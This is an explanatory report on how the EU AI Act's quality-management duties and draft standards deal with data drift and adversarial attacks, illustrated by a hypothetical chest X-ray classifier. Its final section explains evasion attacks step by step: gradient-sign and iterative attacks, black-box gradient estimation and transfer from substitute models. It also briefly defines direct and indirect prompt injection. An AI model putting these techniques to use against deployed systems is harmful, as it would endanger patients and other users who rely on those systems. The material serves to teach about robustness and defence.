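# Adversarial attacks and undetected data drift in the quality management of AI systems

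## What a quality management system is and why AI models strain it

A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Makers of cars, drugs and medical devices have run such systems for decades. The European Union's AI Act, which governs AI products sold or used in the EU, requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems to have one too. High-risk systems are those that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples.

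AI models fit this arrangement badly. In an adversarial attack, someone gives a model inputs designed to make it fail or corrupts the data it learns from. A model's inputs also change after release, which is called data drift, and a model that worked well at launch can then get worse without anyone noticing. Companies rely heavily on technical standards to decide what to test and monitor, but either failure can take a form that no standard has yet described.

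### The vocabulary of quality management

Quality managers use a few terms with fixed meanings. The closest thing to an official glossary for AI products is in CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of the European standard on quality management under the AI Act. JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The finished standard came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

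A requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated and made obligatory: a miner's lamp must survive a fall of one metre, say. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that the product meets the requirement, so somebody drops the lamp. Validation goes further and confirms that the requirements suit the intended purpose. A lamp can pass every drop test and still be useless underground if nobody thought to require that it withstand damp. The committee's own example comes from chemistry: a laboratory that ordinarily measures nitrogen in water can validate the same procedure for human serum. It has to do that work separately, because good results in water are no evidence about serum. (In machine learning a "validation set" is something else, a batch of data that developers hold back while they tune a model, and the committee adds a note to keep the two meanings apart.)

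A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Corrective action removes the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not recur. For example, if a lamp cracks because its plastic is brittle, the corrective action is to change the plastic rather than just replace the lamp.

ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, includes customer expectations in its definition of quality. The CEN/CLC JTC 21 draft defines quality more narrowly, as compliance with regulatory requirements, so a great deal depends on how those requirements are worded.

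Quality management relies on the assumption that a product stays as it was when it passed its tests, which works well for most manufactured goods. The manufacturer tests a sample, fixes the design, controls production so that later units match the sample, and tests again when the design changes. Goods wear out, but engineers can measure how fast and set an inspection interval or expiry date accordingly. Conventional software fits the assumption even better because it does not wear out.

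An AI model's performance can fall after it passes its tests, even if the file itself does not change. The model seems to fit a quality management system because the file in use stays identical to the tested one until the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) issues an update. Its performance can still fall because of how developers make the file and what the tests measured.

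### What a trained model is and what its test score measures

A hypothetical classifier examines chest X-rays and flags those that suggest a collapsed lung, a condition in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, so that a radiologist can read them first. The classifier is a deep learning model, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights using a large collection of X-rays that doctors have already labelled, rather than by writing down what a collapsed lung looks like. A training program runs the images through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes, the developers freeze the weights. The model then turns each new image into a score between 0 and 1, and the product flags the image if the score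 exceeds a threshold.

The weights encode whatever separated the two groups of images in that collection, which may not be what a radiologist would look at. Suppose that many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain when they were X-rayed. The training program can then reach a low error by making the model respond to the drain. Such a model does well wherever drains and collapsed lungs occur together, but badly on the untreated patients the hospital bought it for.

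Developers measure the result on labelled images that they kept out of training. Two numbers matter most. Sensitivity is the share of images showing the condition that the classifier flags; specificity is the share of images without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity at the cost of specificity. Say that both stand at 90%, that 40 hospitals use the product, that each sends it 500 images a month, and that 5% of the images show a collapsed lung. A month's work then looks like this:

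| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 17,100 | 17,200 |
| All images | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The classifier flags 14% of images and misses 100 of the 1,000 cases. Because the condition is rare, about two in three flags are false alarms even though specificity is 90%. An average hospital has 25 cases a month, and the classifier misses two or three of them.

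The 90% sensitivity is an estimate. If the test set contained 400 images of collapsed lungs and the classifier flagged 360, a different 400 would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which puts the true sensitivity at around 87% to 93%. A provider that wants a narrower range can collect more test images.

No quantity of test images settles a different matter, which is the population of X-rays to which the estimate applies. Statisticians speak of a distribution: how often each kind of image, together with its right answer, turns up. Write P for the distribution that produced the test data, Q for the one that the hospitals' daily work produces, and E for the set of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. The test estimates P(E), the share of cases under P that fall in E. The hospitals live with Q(E), and

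Q(E) = P(E) + [Q(E) − P(E)].

The provider can estimate only P(E) from test data drawn from P. The bracket is zero if the two distributions are the same. Otherwise it can be as large as the biggest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases (the total variation distance). If that gap is at most 2 percentage points, the error rate in use is within 2 percentage points of the error rate under P. If nobody has checked how far apart the distributions are, the test score alone guarantees nothing about the error rate in the hospitals.

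While the weights stay frozen, E stays fixed too. In that sense the product has not changed, but Q can still change.

### Drift moves the inputs, and an attacker chooses them

Q can change because the world changes. Suppose ten of the 40 hospitals buy new X-ray machines whose images have a different contrast, and sensitivity at those ten falls to 70%. Together they see 250 cases a month, and they now miss 75 of them instead of 25. Across all 40 hospitals, missed cases rise from 100 to 150 a month, even though nobody has changed the product. The mix of patients can also change, and so can the definition of a positive case, if doctors revise what they count as a collapsed lung worth flagging.

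Whether those 50 extra misses are a nonconformity depends on how the requirement is worded. If the provider wrote "sensitivity of at least 90% on the reference test set", the classifier will always meet the requirement. If it wrote "sensitivity of at least 90% in use", the classifier has failed, but the provider can find that out only by obtaining ground truth (the correct answer for each case, established independently of the model) from the hospitals. The first requirement is far easier to verify but gives almost no protection against drift.

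An attacker can also deliberately move Q toward E. An average error rate then loses most of its meaning. Suppose a much better classifier errs on one image in a million. A test on 10,000 images would very probably find no errors. But an attacker who has found one failing image can submit it repeatedly, and the error rate on those submissions is 100%. Reliability engineers commonly rank faults by multiplying how often each one occurs by how much harm it does. Attacks have no stable frequency to use in that calculation, because attackers repeat whatever works. An attacker who can alter the training data can also add chosen inputs to E before the provider runs its first test.

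The harm may not stand out in the overall figures. Suppose that someone with access to one hospital's image archive alters every X-ray of a collapsed lung so that the classifier misses all 25 of that hospital's monthly cases. Sensitivity across the 40 hospitals falls from 90% to 87.75%, which a busy provider might mistake for an ordinary bad month.

Corrective action is also harder for a trained model. An engineer who traces a lamp's fault to brittle plastic changes the plastic and leaves the rest of the lamp alone. A wrong answer from a deep learning model seldom traces back to one weight or one line of code. The usual remedy is to retrain on better data, which can shift all the weights and so change E everywhere. The new version will misclassify some images that the old one classified correctly, and the provider has to repeat the whole verification to find them.

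EU legislators considered both problems. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, list "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI systems, and present the Act as filling a gap in ordinary product law.

### Whom Article 17 binds and what it demands

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a QMS. In the X-ray example, the provider is the company selling the classifier. The hospitals are deployers, organisations that use the system in their own work. The Act gives deployers other duties but does not require them to run a QMS. *Design of a Quality Management System* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2024) describes the obligation as falling on deployers too, but the article names only providers. This division makes drift harder to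 monitor, because the provider must have a monitoring system but the hospitals hold the images and the eventual diagnoses.

The purpose of the QMS is to ensure that the provider complies with the Act as a whole. For the AI system itself, as Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma summarise the rules, compliance covers risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers and human oversight, along with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, which incorporates the 2026 amendments, lists thirteen things that the written system must contain at a minimum. Grouped by purpose, they are:

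| Purpose | Points | What the provider must set down |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to comply | (a), (e) | A compliance strategy, including how it manages modifications; the standards it applies, and what it does where they fall short |
| Building and testing | (b), (c), (d), (f) | Procedures for design, development and quality control; tests before, during and after development, and how often; data management |
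| Handling risk and watching the system in use | (g), (h), (i) | A risk management system; post-market monitoring; reporting of serious incidents |
| Running the organisation | (j), (k), (l), (m) | Communication with authorities and customers; record-keeping; resources and security of supply; who answers for what |

Several of these points bear directly on attacks and drift. Point (d) requires tests before and after development, at a frequency the provider must state, so a single round of testing before launch is not enough. Point (f), on data management, covers only what the provider does with data before release and for the purpose of release. The data that reach the model once hospitals are using it therefore fall under point (h), post-market monitoring, the provider's planned collection and review of evidence on how the system performs in use.

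Point (e) matters most for risks that harmonised standards do not cover. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Where the standards do not cover all the relevant requirements, or the provider does not apply them in full, the provider must still comply, and point (e) requires it to document the other means it will use.

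The Act lets small and medium-sized firms implement the thirteen points in proportion to their size, as long as they keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance needs. The amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17 through the governance rules they already follow, but not the points on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. Companies that already run a QMS under another EU product law may add the new elements to it. The X-ray company will normally do this, since medical device makers commonly work to ISO 13485, their industry's quality standard.

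### When the duties begin

As of December 2026 Article 17 does not yet apply to anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates, citing the late arrival of standards and of national supervisory authorities. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, depend on how a system comes to count as high-risk:

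- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, which Annex I lists.

Medical devices are in Annex I, so the X-ray company has until August 2028, though the requirements that will apply by then are less certain than the date. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well. In those areas, the Act's requirements, including Article 17, may be reduced. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a pending Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and exempt medical devices from all but a few provisions of the Act. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider reform of device law on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband,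 the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

If the company lawfully sells its first unit before August 2028, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, at which point all of them apply. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The recital that explains this rule leaves open whether retraining the same network on newer images, the usual remedy for drift, counts as a significant change. If it does, a company that retrains its model to keep it current must meet requirements it could have avoided by letting the model degrade.

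## What the standards cover and what they leave to the provider

The AI Act sets the results a provider must achieve but mostly leaves the choice of techniques open. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate" by a test or a number. Legislators rely on technical standards for that detail. By December 2026, the standards bodies had drafted much of the detail for attacks but very little for drift.

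### How the presumption of conformity works

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The X-ray company can lawfully sell its classifier without following any of them, but it then has to demonstrate by other means that it meets each requirement of the Act. If it follows a cited standard, an inspector who doubts its compliance has to show why.

A harmonised standard meant to confer the presumption of conformity has an Annex ZA, where a table shows how far the presumption extends by matching the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The table can contain conditions. For example, in the table that CEN/CLC JTC 21 drew up for the draft quality management standard, the clause on risk management counts towards Article 17 only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which a different standard covers. The presumption ends if the Commission removes the standard's reference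 from the Official Journal.

Article 17(1)(e) requires providers to document other means where standards fall short, and the committee's draft sets out a procedure for doing so. For each requirement, the provider chooses one or more of four routes: a cited harmonised standard, a "common specification" (technical rules that the Commission adopts), some other standard, or a technical solution of its own. The draft's example is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a method it developed in-house after a detailed risk assessment. A provider that uses an uncited standard or its own solution must list the requirements that no cited standard covers in full, justify its measures for each, and hold objective evidence that it meets them.

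To do this for drift, the X-ray company might write that hospitals replace their scanners, that no cited standard covers the consequences, and that it will therefore compare the classifier's flags with the final diagnoses for a sample of patients at each hospital every month. It would then need evidence that the comparison works, such as a trial in which the comparison detected a known fall in sensitivity.

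The company can produce that sort of evidence for a failure it has thought of, but for an attack that nobody has invented yet, it can offer at most a record of the attacks it has tried.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act contains the technical requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its operating environment. Providers may achieve this partly through backups and fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

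The word "drift" does not appear in Article 15. A new X-ray machine with a different contrast could count as an inconsistency in the environment, and a lawyer would probably use that argument to bring drift under the fourth paragraph. The first paragraph may be a better basis, because it requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. A classifier whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% at ten hospitals is not performing consistently. But the Act doesn't specify how large a fall is too large, over what period, or whether to average it across all hospitals.

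The rule on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn" in use, which arguably excludes the X-ray classifier because its weights stay frozen between updates. But the classifier's errors can still affect its next version. If radiologists look more closely at the images it flags, and the company later retrains it on their findings, collapsed lungs that the old version missed are more likely to enter the new training data labelled as healthy.

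Article 15(5) is far more specific about attacks. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five things:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component that the provider builds on
- adversarial examples or model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs that the model will get wrong
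- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model
- model flaws.

The Act lists data poisoning by name, but a reader can only infer drift from its general wording. A provider that has never considered poisoning has therefore overlooked a more explicit part of the law than one that has never considered drift.

### EN 18286 and its general duties

In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC presented the finished quality management standard in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

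The protection that citation gives is less certain than it sounds. The European Commission's request for the standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the duty to run a QMS is in Article 17 and the duty to monitor a system in use is in Article 72. The draft's Annex ZA nevertheless lists both, and assigns the whole of Article 72 to a single clause on post-market monitoring. While the text was still a draft, the standards expert Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that compliance "will hopefully confer" the presumption for Article 17. A provider relying on the presumption for monitoring should check that the published annex still has the row on Article 72, and that the Commission's decision doesn't restrict it.

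The draft that CEN/CLC JTC 21 released for public comment in October 2025 does not contain the words "drift" or "adversarial". It gives providers general duties that would apply to either problem, and the value of those duties depends on what triggers them. The committee may have changed individual clauses before publication.

Clause 5.3.3 requires top management to make someone responsible for following the technological and regulatory state of the art, where the provider needs this for planning, risk management or monitoring. At the X-ray company, someone should therefore be reading the research on attacks against medical imaging models. This is the only general duty that concerns developments outside the company, and by fulfilling it a company can learn of a danger before anything goes wrong with its own product.

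Clause 9.3, on changes to the AI system, requires the provider to keep reviewing the system. Once the provider has identified a change, it must deal with any harm to quality, any risk it had not previously documented and accepted, and any "gaps in monitoring and detection measures". The last item is useful because it treats weak monitoring as a problem in itself. It is doubtful, though, that the clause applies to drift. A new scanner, for example, changes the hospital's images but not the classifier. A cautious provider will still treat this as a change to the system, but others could argue that the clause doesn't require them to act.

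Clause 9.4 covers post-market monitoring. The provider must plan an "active and systematic" approach, taking into account the performance of the system, its reliance on deployers and any technical constraints. It must gather information from deployers, logs, authorities and complaints. If it can't monitor the system directly, the instructions for use must include appropriate monitoring requirements for the deployer where these are necessary to reduce risk. Clause 9.4.5 also requires the provider to act on "new and emerging risks", which seems suited to dangers that no standard lists.

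Its wording is more limited. The duty begins when monitoring or information received indicates that the provider is not keeping a risk at an acceptable level. The examples given are complaints and incident reports, so someone must already have noticed a problem.

The 50 extra misses a month at the hospitals with new scanners might never trigger the duty in clause 9.4.5, because they may not lead to a complaint or an incident report. A radiologist reads the unflagged images too, so most of those patients still get a diagnosis, a few hours late, and the radiologist may have no reason to check whether the software flagged the image. An auditor could reply that a company with no access to diagnoses was not monitoring performance, as clause 9.4.3 requires. The company could answer that it is to consider technical constraints under the same clause, and that the hospitals hold the diagnoses. The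 draft does not settle that argument.

Clause 9.4.7 comes closest to describing drift. The provider must define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, including "time-based performance deviations and shifts" and the tolerances within which a deviation is acceptable. It must also set numerical limits or other verifiable measures for its tests before release. The provider chooses the numbers in both cases. Under this clause, two companies selling the same classifier to the same 40 hospitals could set different limits. One might treat a fall of more than three percentage points in overall sensitivity as a breach, while the other allows a fall of up to ten. If overall sensitivity drops from 90% to 85% after the new scanners arrive, the first company has a nonconformity to correct and the second does not. If the second company applied its ten-point limit to each hospital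 separately, which the clause also allows, it would find breaches at the ten hospitals where sensitivity fell by twenty points.

The draft is weaker still on attacks that arrive through suppliers. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The provider *shall* monitor its suppliers, including those that sell it training data, but it only *should* tell them that it expects no known vulnerabilities and wants to hear of any they discover later. A company that buys labelled X-rays from a data broker can therefore conform to the standard without asking whether anyone might have tampered with them.

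### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a separate document from the same committee, contains most of the detail on attacks. It supports Article 15(5) and follows its structure. For each of the five classes of attack, it has subclauses headed prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

Data poisoning shows how the five differ. The X-ray company could prevent it by accepting training images only from sources it has checked, and detect it by searching for labels that differ from a second reading. If it found altered images, it could respond by withdrawing the affected version and resolve the problem by removing the images and retraining. The draft defines control as limiting the consequences over time so that the system can stay in operation, which the company could do by having a radiologist eventually read every image, flagged or not.

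The standard's definitions decide what it covers. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. A large sticker in the corner of an X-ray hardly fits that definition, but it probably counts as model evasion, which the draft defines more widely to include any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also extends data poisoning beyond the training data mentioned in the Act to data that a system uses in operation, including documents that a language model looks up before it answers.

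The draft has a separate clause on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, and defines two attacks that mainly affect such systems. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system to make it act against its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page or file that the system will later read. The clause is short, starting on page 35 with the next chapter starting on page 36, and it lacks the five subheadings that every other class of attack has. The draft therefore gives providers the least structure in the area where attackers have gained the most new opportunities since 2023.

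A chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team exercises in which testers combine methods as a real attacker might. One subclause covers what the tester assumes the attacker knows. This assumption can decide the result, because a defence that stops an outsider who sees only the classifier's outputs may fail against someone who has a copy of its weights.

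According to its scope statement, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. However, the section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings. That leaves room for principles, but hardly for a numerical limit for every attack and type of system. If 4% of attacks succeed in a provider's adversarial test, the provider will probably still have to argue for itself that 4% is acceptable.

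The standard states that protective techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for all kinds of system. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The standard also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. It therefore follows the same logic as Article 17(1)(e), and even a company that follows the standard will in places have to write its own justification.

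None of this carries a presumption of conformity yet. National standards bodies had from 7 May to 6 July 2026 to comment on the draft, according to the Serbian institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026). The draft's cover carries a warning not to call it a European Standard. A provider can use the draft as a source of ideas, or as an "other technical specification" for which the provider bears the burden of proof, but should expect the text to change.

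### Robustness has a project number and little else

Drift would most naturally belong in a standard on robustness. When CEN/CLC JTC 21 released its quality management draft in October 2025, it planned to cover robustness and accuracy in the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". The first part was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split up this work. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers only logging, and robustness became a separate project, prEN 18229-5, in August 2026.

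As a rough guide, EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025 and the Commission cited it a year later. At that pace, the robustness standard would have to go out for comment by December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the Annex III duties begin in December 2027. The X-ray company has a later deadline, so it is more likely to have the standard in time. Credit-scoring companies, whose data shift when interest rates change, may well have to start without it.

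The logging draft helps a little in the meantime. It includes a clause on which events a system should record for post-market monitoring, and a provider needs a record of its classifier's inputs and outputs to investigate drift or an attack. But a log of images and scores doesn't include the patient's eventual diagnosis, so a provider can use it to detect a change in the inputs but needs other data to tell whether the outputs have become wrong.

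### What other documents add

Several standards and guidelines from outside the AI Act programme fill some of these gaps. They give no presumption of conformity under the Act, so a provider that uses them must itself show that it meets the Act's requirements.

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has published a general security standard for AI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), numbered EN 304 223. It covers deep neural networks, including generative models, and risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a reference page for software architects. The ETSI work grew out of a 2025 British government code of practice, which requires operators to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time and names both data drift and data poisoning as possible causes. Few official documents mention the two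 failures in the same sentence, though they can look identical to an operator.

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Smith reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, has compared it with Article 17 point by point. On post-market monitoring, BSI found that ISO/IEC 42001 provides for evaluating the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires the provider to follow each product in use. On data management, the standard offers controls that a company can select or leave out. ISO 9001 has nothing specific on post-market monitoring or data management.

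The ISO/IEC 24029 series is much more technical and deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour. For example, an engineer could try to prove that no change in brightness of up to 2% will switch the classifier's answer on a given X-ray. A successful proof is far stronger than a test on samples because it covers every such change, but it covers nothing else. The standard leaves the user to decide whether brightness is the property to worry about and whether 2% is the right range.

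The American standards agency NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks and defences, AI 100-2, which covers predictive and generative AI separately. It is a report, so nobody can certify compliance with it, but it explains how attacks work in more depth than a standard usually does. NIST has revised it once, in 2025. Japan's guideline on machine learning quality, from the research institute AIST, is stronger on drift. It treats maintaining quality during operation as a property that developers must plan for from the start, along with others such as the coverage of the training data.

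Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Public guidelines in Britain and Japan have described drift for years, so a provider could not credibly claim that drift was unforeseeable, even though the draft of EN 18286 never mentions it.

### Four things "not codified" can mean

Quality managers sometimes describe a risk as "not codified". This can mean that a standard does not name the risk, that it names the risk without giving a method, that it gives a method without a pass mark, or that a suitable text exists but the Commission has not cited it. The amount of work left to the provider differs considerably between these cases.

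| What is missing | Example in December 2026 | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the risk | Drift, in the 2025 draft of EN 18286 | The realisation that the risk exists, and everything below |
| A method | Feedback loops, which the same draft mentions only in a note | A way to measure the risk and reduce it, with reasons |
| A pass mark | Proofs of robustness under ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The range of inputs to cover and the result that counts as good enough |
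| A citation | Evasion attacks, in the draft cybersecurity standard | Its own proof of compliance, and a fresh look when the text changes |

A missing citation is mostly a legal inconvenience, since the engineering advice doesn't change when the Official Journal publishes the reference. A missing pass mark is harder to deal with, because someone has to judge how much harm is tolerable, such as how many late diagnoses, and it may be unclear who should decide. If the method is missing, the company needs research skills that a small firm may not have. The clause on following the state of the art matters most when nobody has named the risk at all, because a company following its own procedures then has no reason to start work on it.

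The conditions can also overlap. For evasion attacks on the X-ray classifier, the draft cybersecurity standard names the attack and gives some methods, but it has not yet been cited in the Official Journal and very likely sets no pass mark. A company that waits for the citation may still have to choose its own threshold.

### Detailed rules or general duties

People disagree about whether standards should contain more detail, and both sides have good arguments. One argument for more detail is that it would help buyers compare products. A hospital choosing between two classifiers learns little from knowing that both conform to EN 18286 if one maker tolerates a three-point fall in sensitivity and the other a ten-point fall.

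A numerical threshold is also easier to enforce because an inspector can check it. A dispute over what is "appropriate" can lead to a long exchange of expert opinions, which the company is likely to win because it knows its product best. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to see its threshold before the product goes on sale. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, argued for clear requirements while the committee was writing EN 18286.

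Supporters of general duties argue that standards are written too slowly to keep up with new attacks. EN 18286 took a year to get from public comment to citation, even under an accelerated procedure. This procedure, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, allows publication directly after a positive vote on the draft, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. A researcher can publish a new attack in an afternoon. A detailed list of attacks will therefore always be somewhat out of date, and a company that tests only against the list will have a clean record even though its product is exposed to newer attacks. Attackers can also buy the standard. If it prescribes a particular test, they know which attacks every certified product can withstand and can look for others.

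No single rule about how quickly to detect a fall in performance would suit both lenders and hospitals. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, while a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient's lung had collapsed. Detailed standards also move decisions about acceptable harm from legislators to technical committees, whose working methods are disputed. The European Ombudsman criticised the standards process in November 2026.

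The argument about speed is a strong reason to leave lists of threats out of a standard, but a much weaker reason to leave out requirements for evidence. A standard could require every provider to state how many confirmed outcomes it obtains from each site, how long they take to arrive, and the smallest fall in performance it could detect with them. This rule would apply to both lenders and hospitals, and a new kind of attack would not make it obsolete. It would also let the hospital compare its two suppliers. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to define what counts as a breach, but not to show that it would detect one.

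## How adversarial attacks on deep learning models work

Most attacks on deep learning models use the gradient, which lists how quickly a model's error changes as each number in the calculation changes. Developers use the gradient when building a model to adjust its weights so that the error falls. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use the gradient to adjust an input, such as an X-ray, so that the error rises.

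### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the model is already in use and the attacker alters an input. Suppose someone wants the X-ray classifier to miss a collapsed lung. Call the image x, a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and call the right answer y. The model computes a score f(x). The loss L(f(x), y) is the quantity that the training program made small. It is close to zero when the score is near the right answer and grows as the score moves away. The attacker looks for a change d, with one number for each pixel, that solves this problem:

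maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i.

The limit e keeps the change hard to see. An ordinary digital image has 256 grey levels, so with e = 2/255 no pixel changes by more than two levels, and a radiologist would be unlikely to notice the difference.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, but close to x the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. Then

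L(f(x + d), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

Each term involves a single pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best permitted choice is dᵢ = e. If it is negative, the best choice is dᵢ = −e. In short,

dᵢ = e × sign(gᵢ),

and the loss rises by about e × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the one-step gradient-sign attack, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It needs one gradient calculation, about as much work as training the model on one image once.

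The straight-line approximation gets worse further from x, so a stronger version of the attack takes many small steps. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount a, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and moves again:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + a × sign(g(t))].

Here "clip" means moving any pixel value that is more than e from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. Researchers commonly run a few dozen steps.

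A very simple classifier makes it clear why such tiny changes matter. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixels, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and let the product flag the image when s is above zero. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Say that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens each of the others by the same amount. One pixel's contribution is minute, about 0.00008, but all the contributions push the score the same way, so it falls by

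50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 3.9.

If the product converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, a score of 2 means an 88% predicted chance of a collapsed lung. The attack lowers the score to −1.9 and the predicted chance to 13%.

If random noise instead moves each pixel up or down by 2/255 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only √50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.02. The chosen change is 224 times as effective. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size. An engineer who tests the classifier by adding random noise would conclude that it is extremely stable.

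Battista Biggio and colleagues treated evasion as an optimisation problem in 2013, for older kinds of classifier and small neural networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They suggested that it arises because each layer of a network can amplify a small change, and these effects multiply across layers. Brau and colleagues add that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

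### What the attacker knows and can change

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning.

Attackers of the same model can have opposite aims. A saboteur might want the X-ray classifier to miss collapsed lungs, while someone making a false insurance claim might want it to flag a healthy lung as collapsed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) reports on a workshop where security experts expected attacks wherever defeating a model would earn a criminal money or give a state an advantage. At that time, most known attacks had taken place in research settings.

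The gradient attack requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and read the scores, but can still estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel at a time and recording how the score changes. For the X-ray classifier, this takes about 50,000 submissions, which would take a hospital that sends 500 images a month more than eight years at its normal volume. Attackers need fewer queries if they change whole blocks of pixels at once and keep a random change only if it moves the score in the right direction. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that search without gradients is often enough to break a published defence. If the product returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", each query reveals less and the search takes longer. These limits don't slow an attacker who has a private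 copy of the product to experiment on.

An attacker can also fool a model without querying it. The attacker trains a substitute on public X-rays, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting image to the real product. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. The match needn't be close. In the linear example, if the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real ones for only 60% of pixels, the changes to the other 40% work against the attacker. The net shift is then a fifth of 3.9, or about 0.8, which is still about 45 times the effect of random noise.

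Attackers don't have to respect the limit e either. Researchers chose it because it is easy to state and compute with, and many harmless-looking changes fall outside it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers shifted the hue and saturation of the images while preserving brightness, and the accuracy of image classifiers fell below the 10% expected from guessing. A person would still recognise a frog that had been turned blue. According to the same paper, rotating an image or moving it sideways can also cause errors in leading models.

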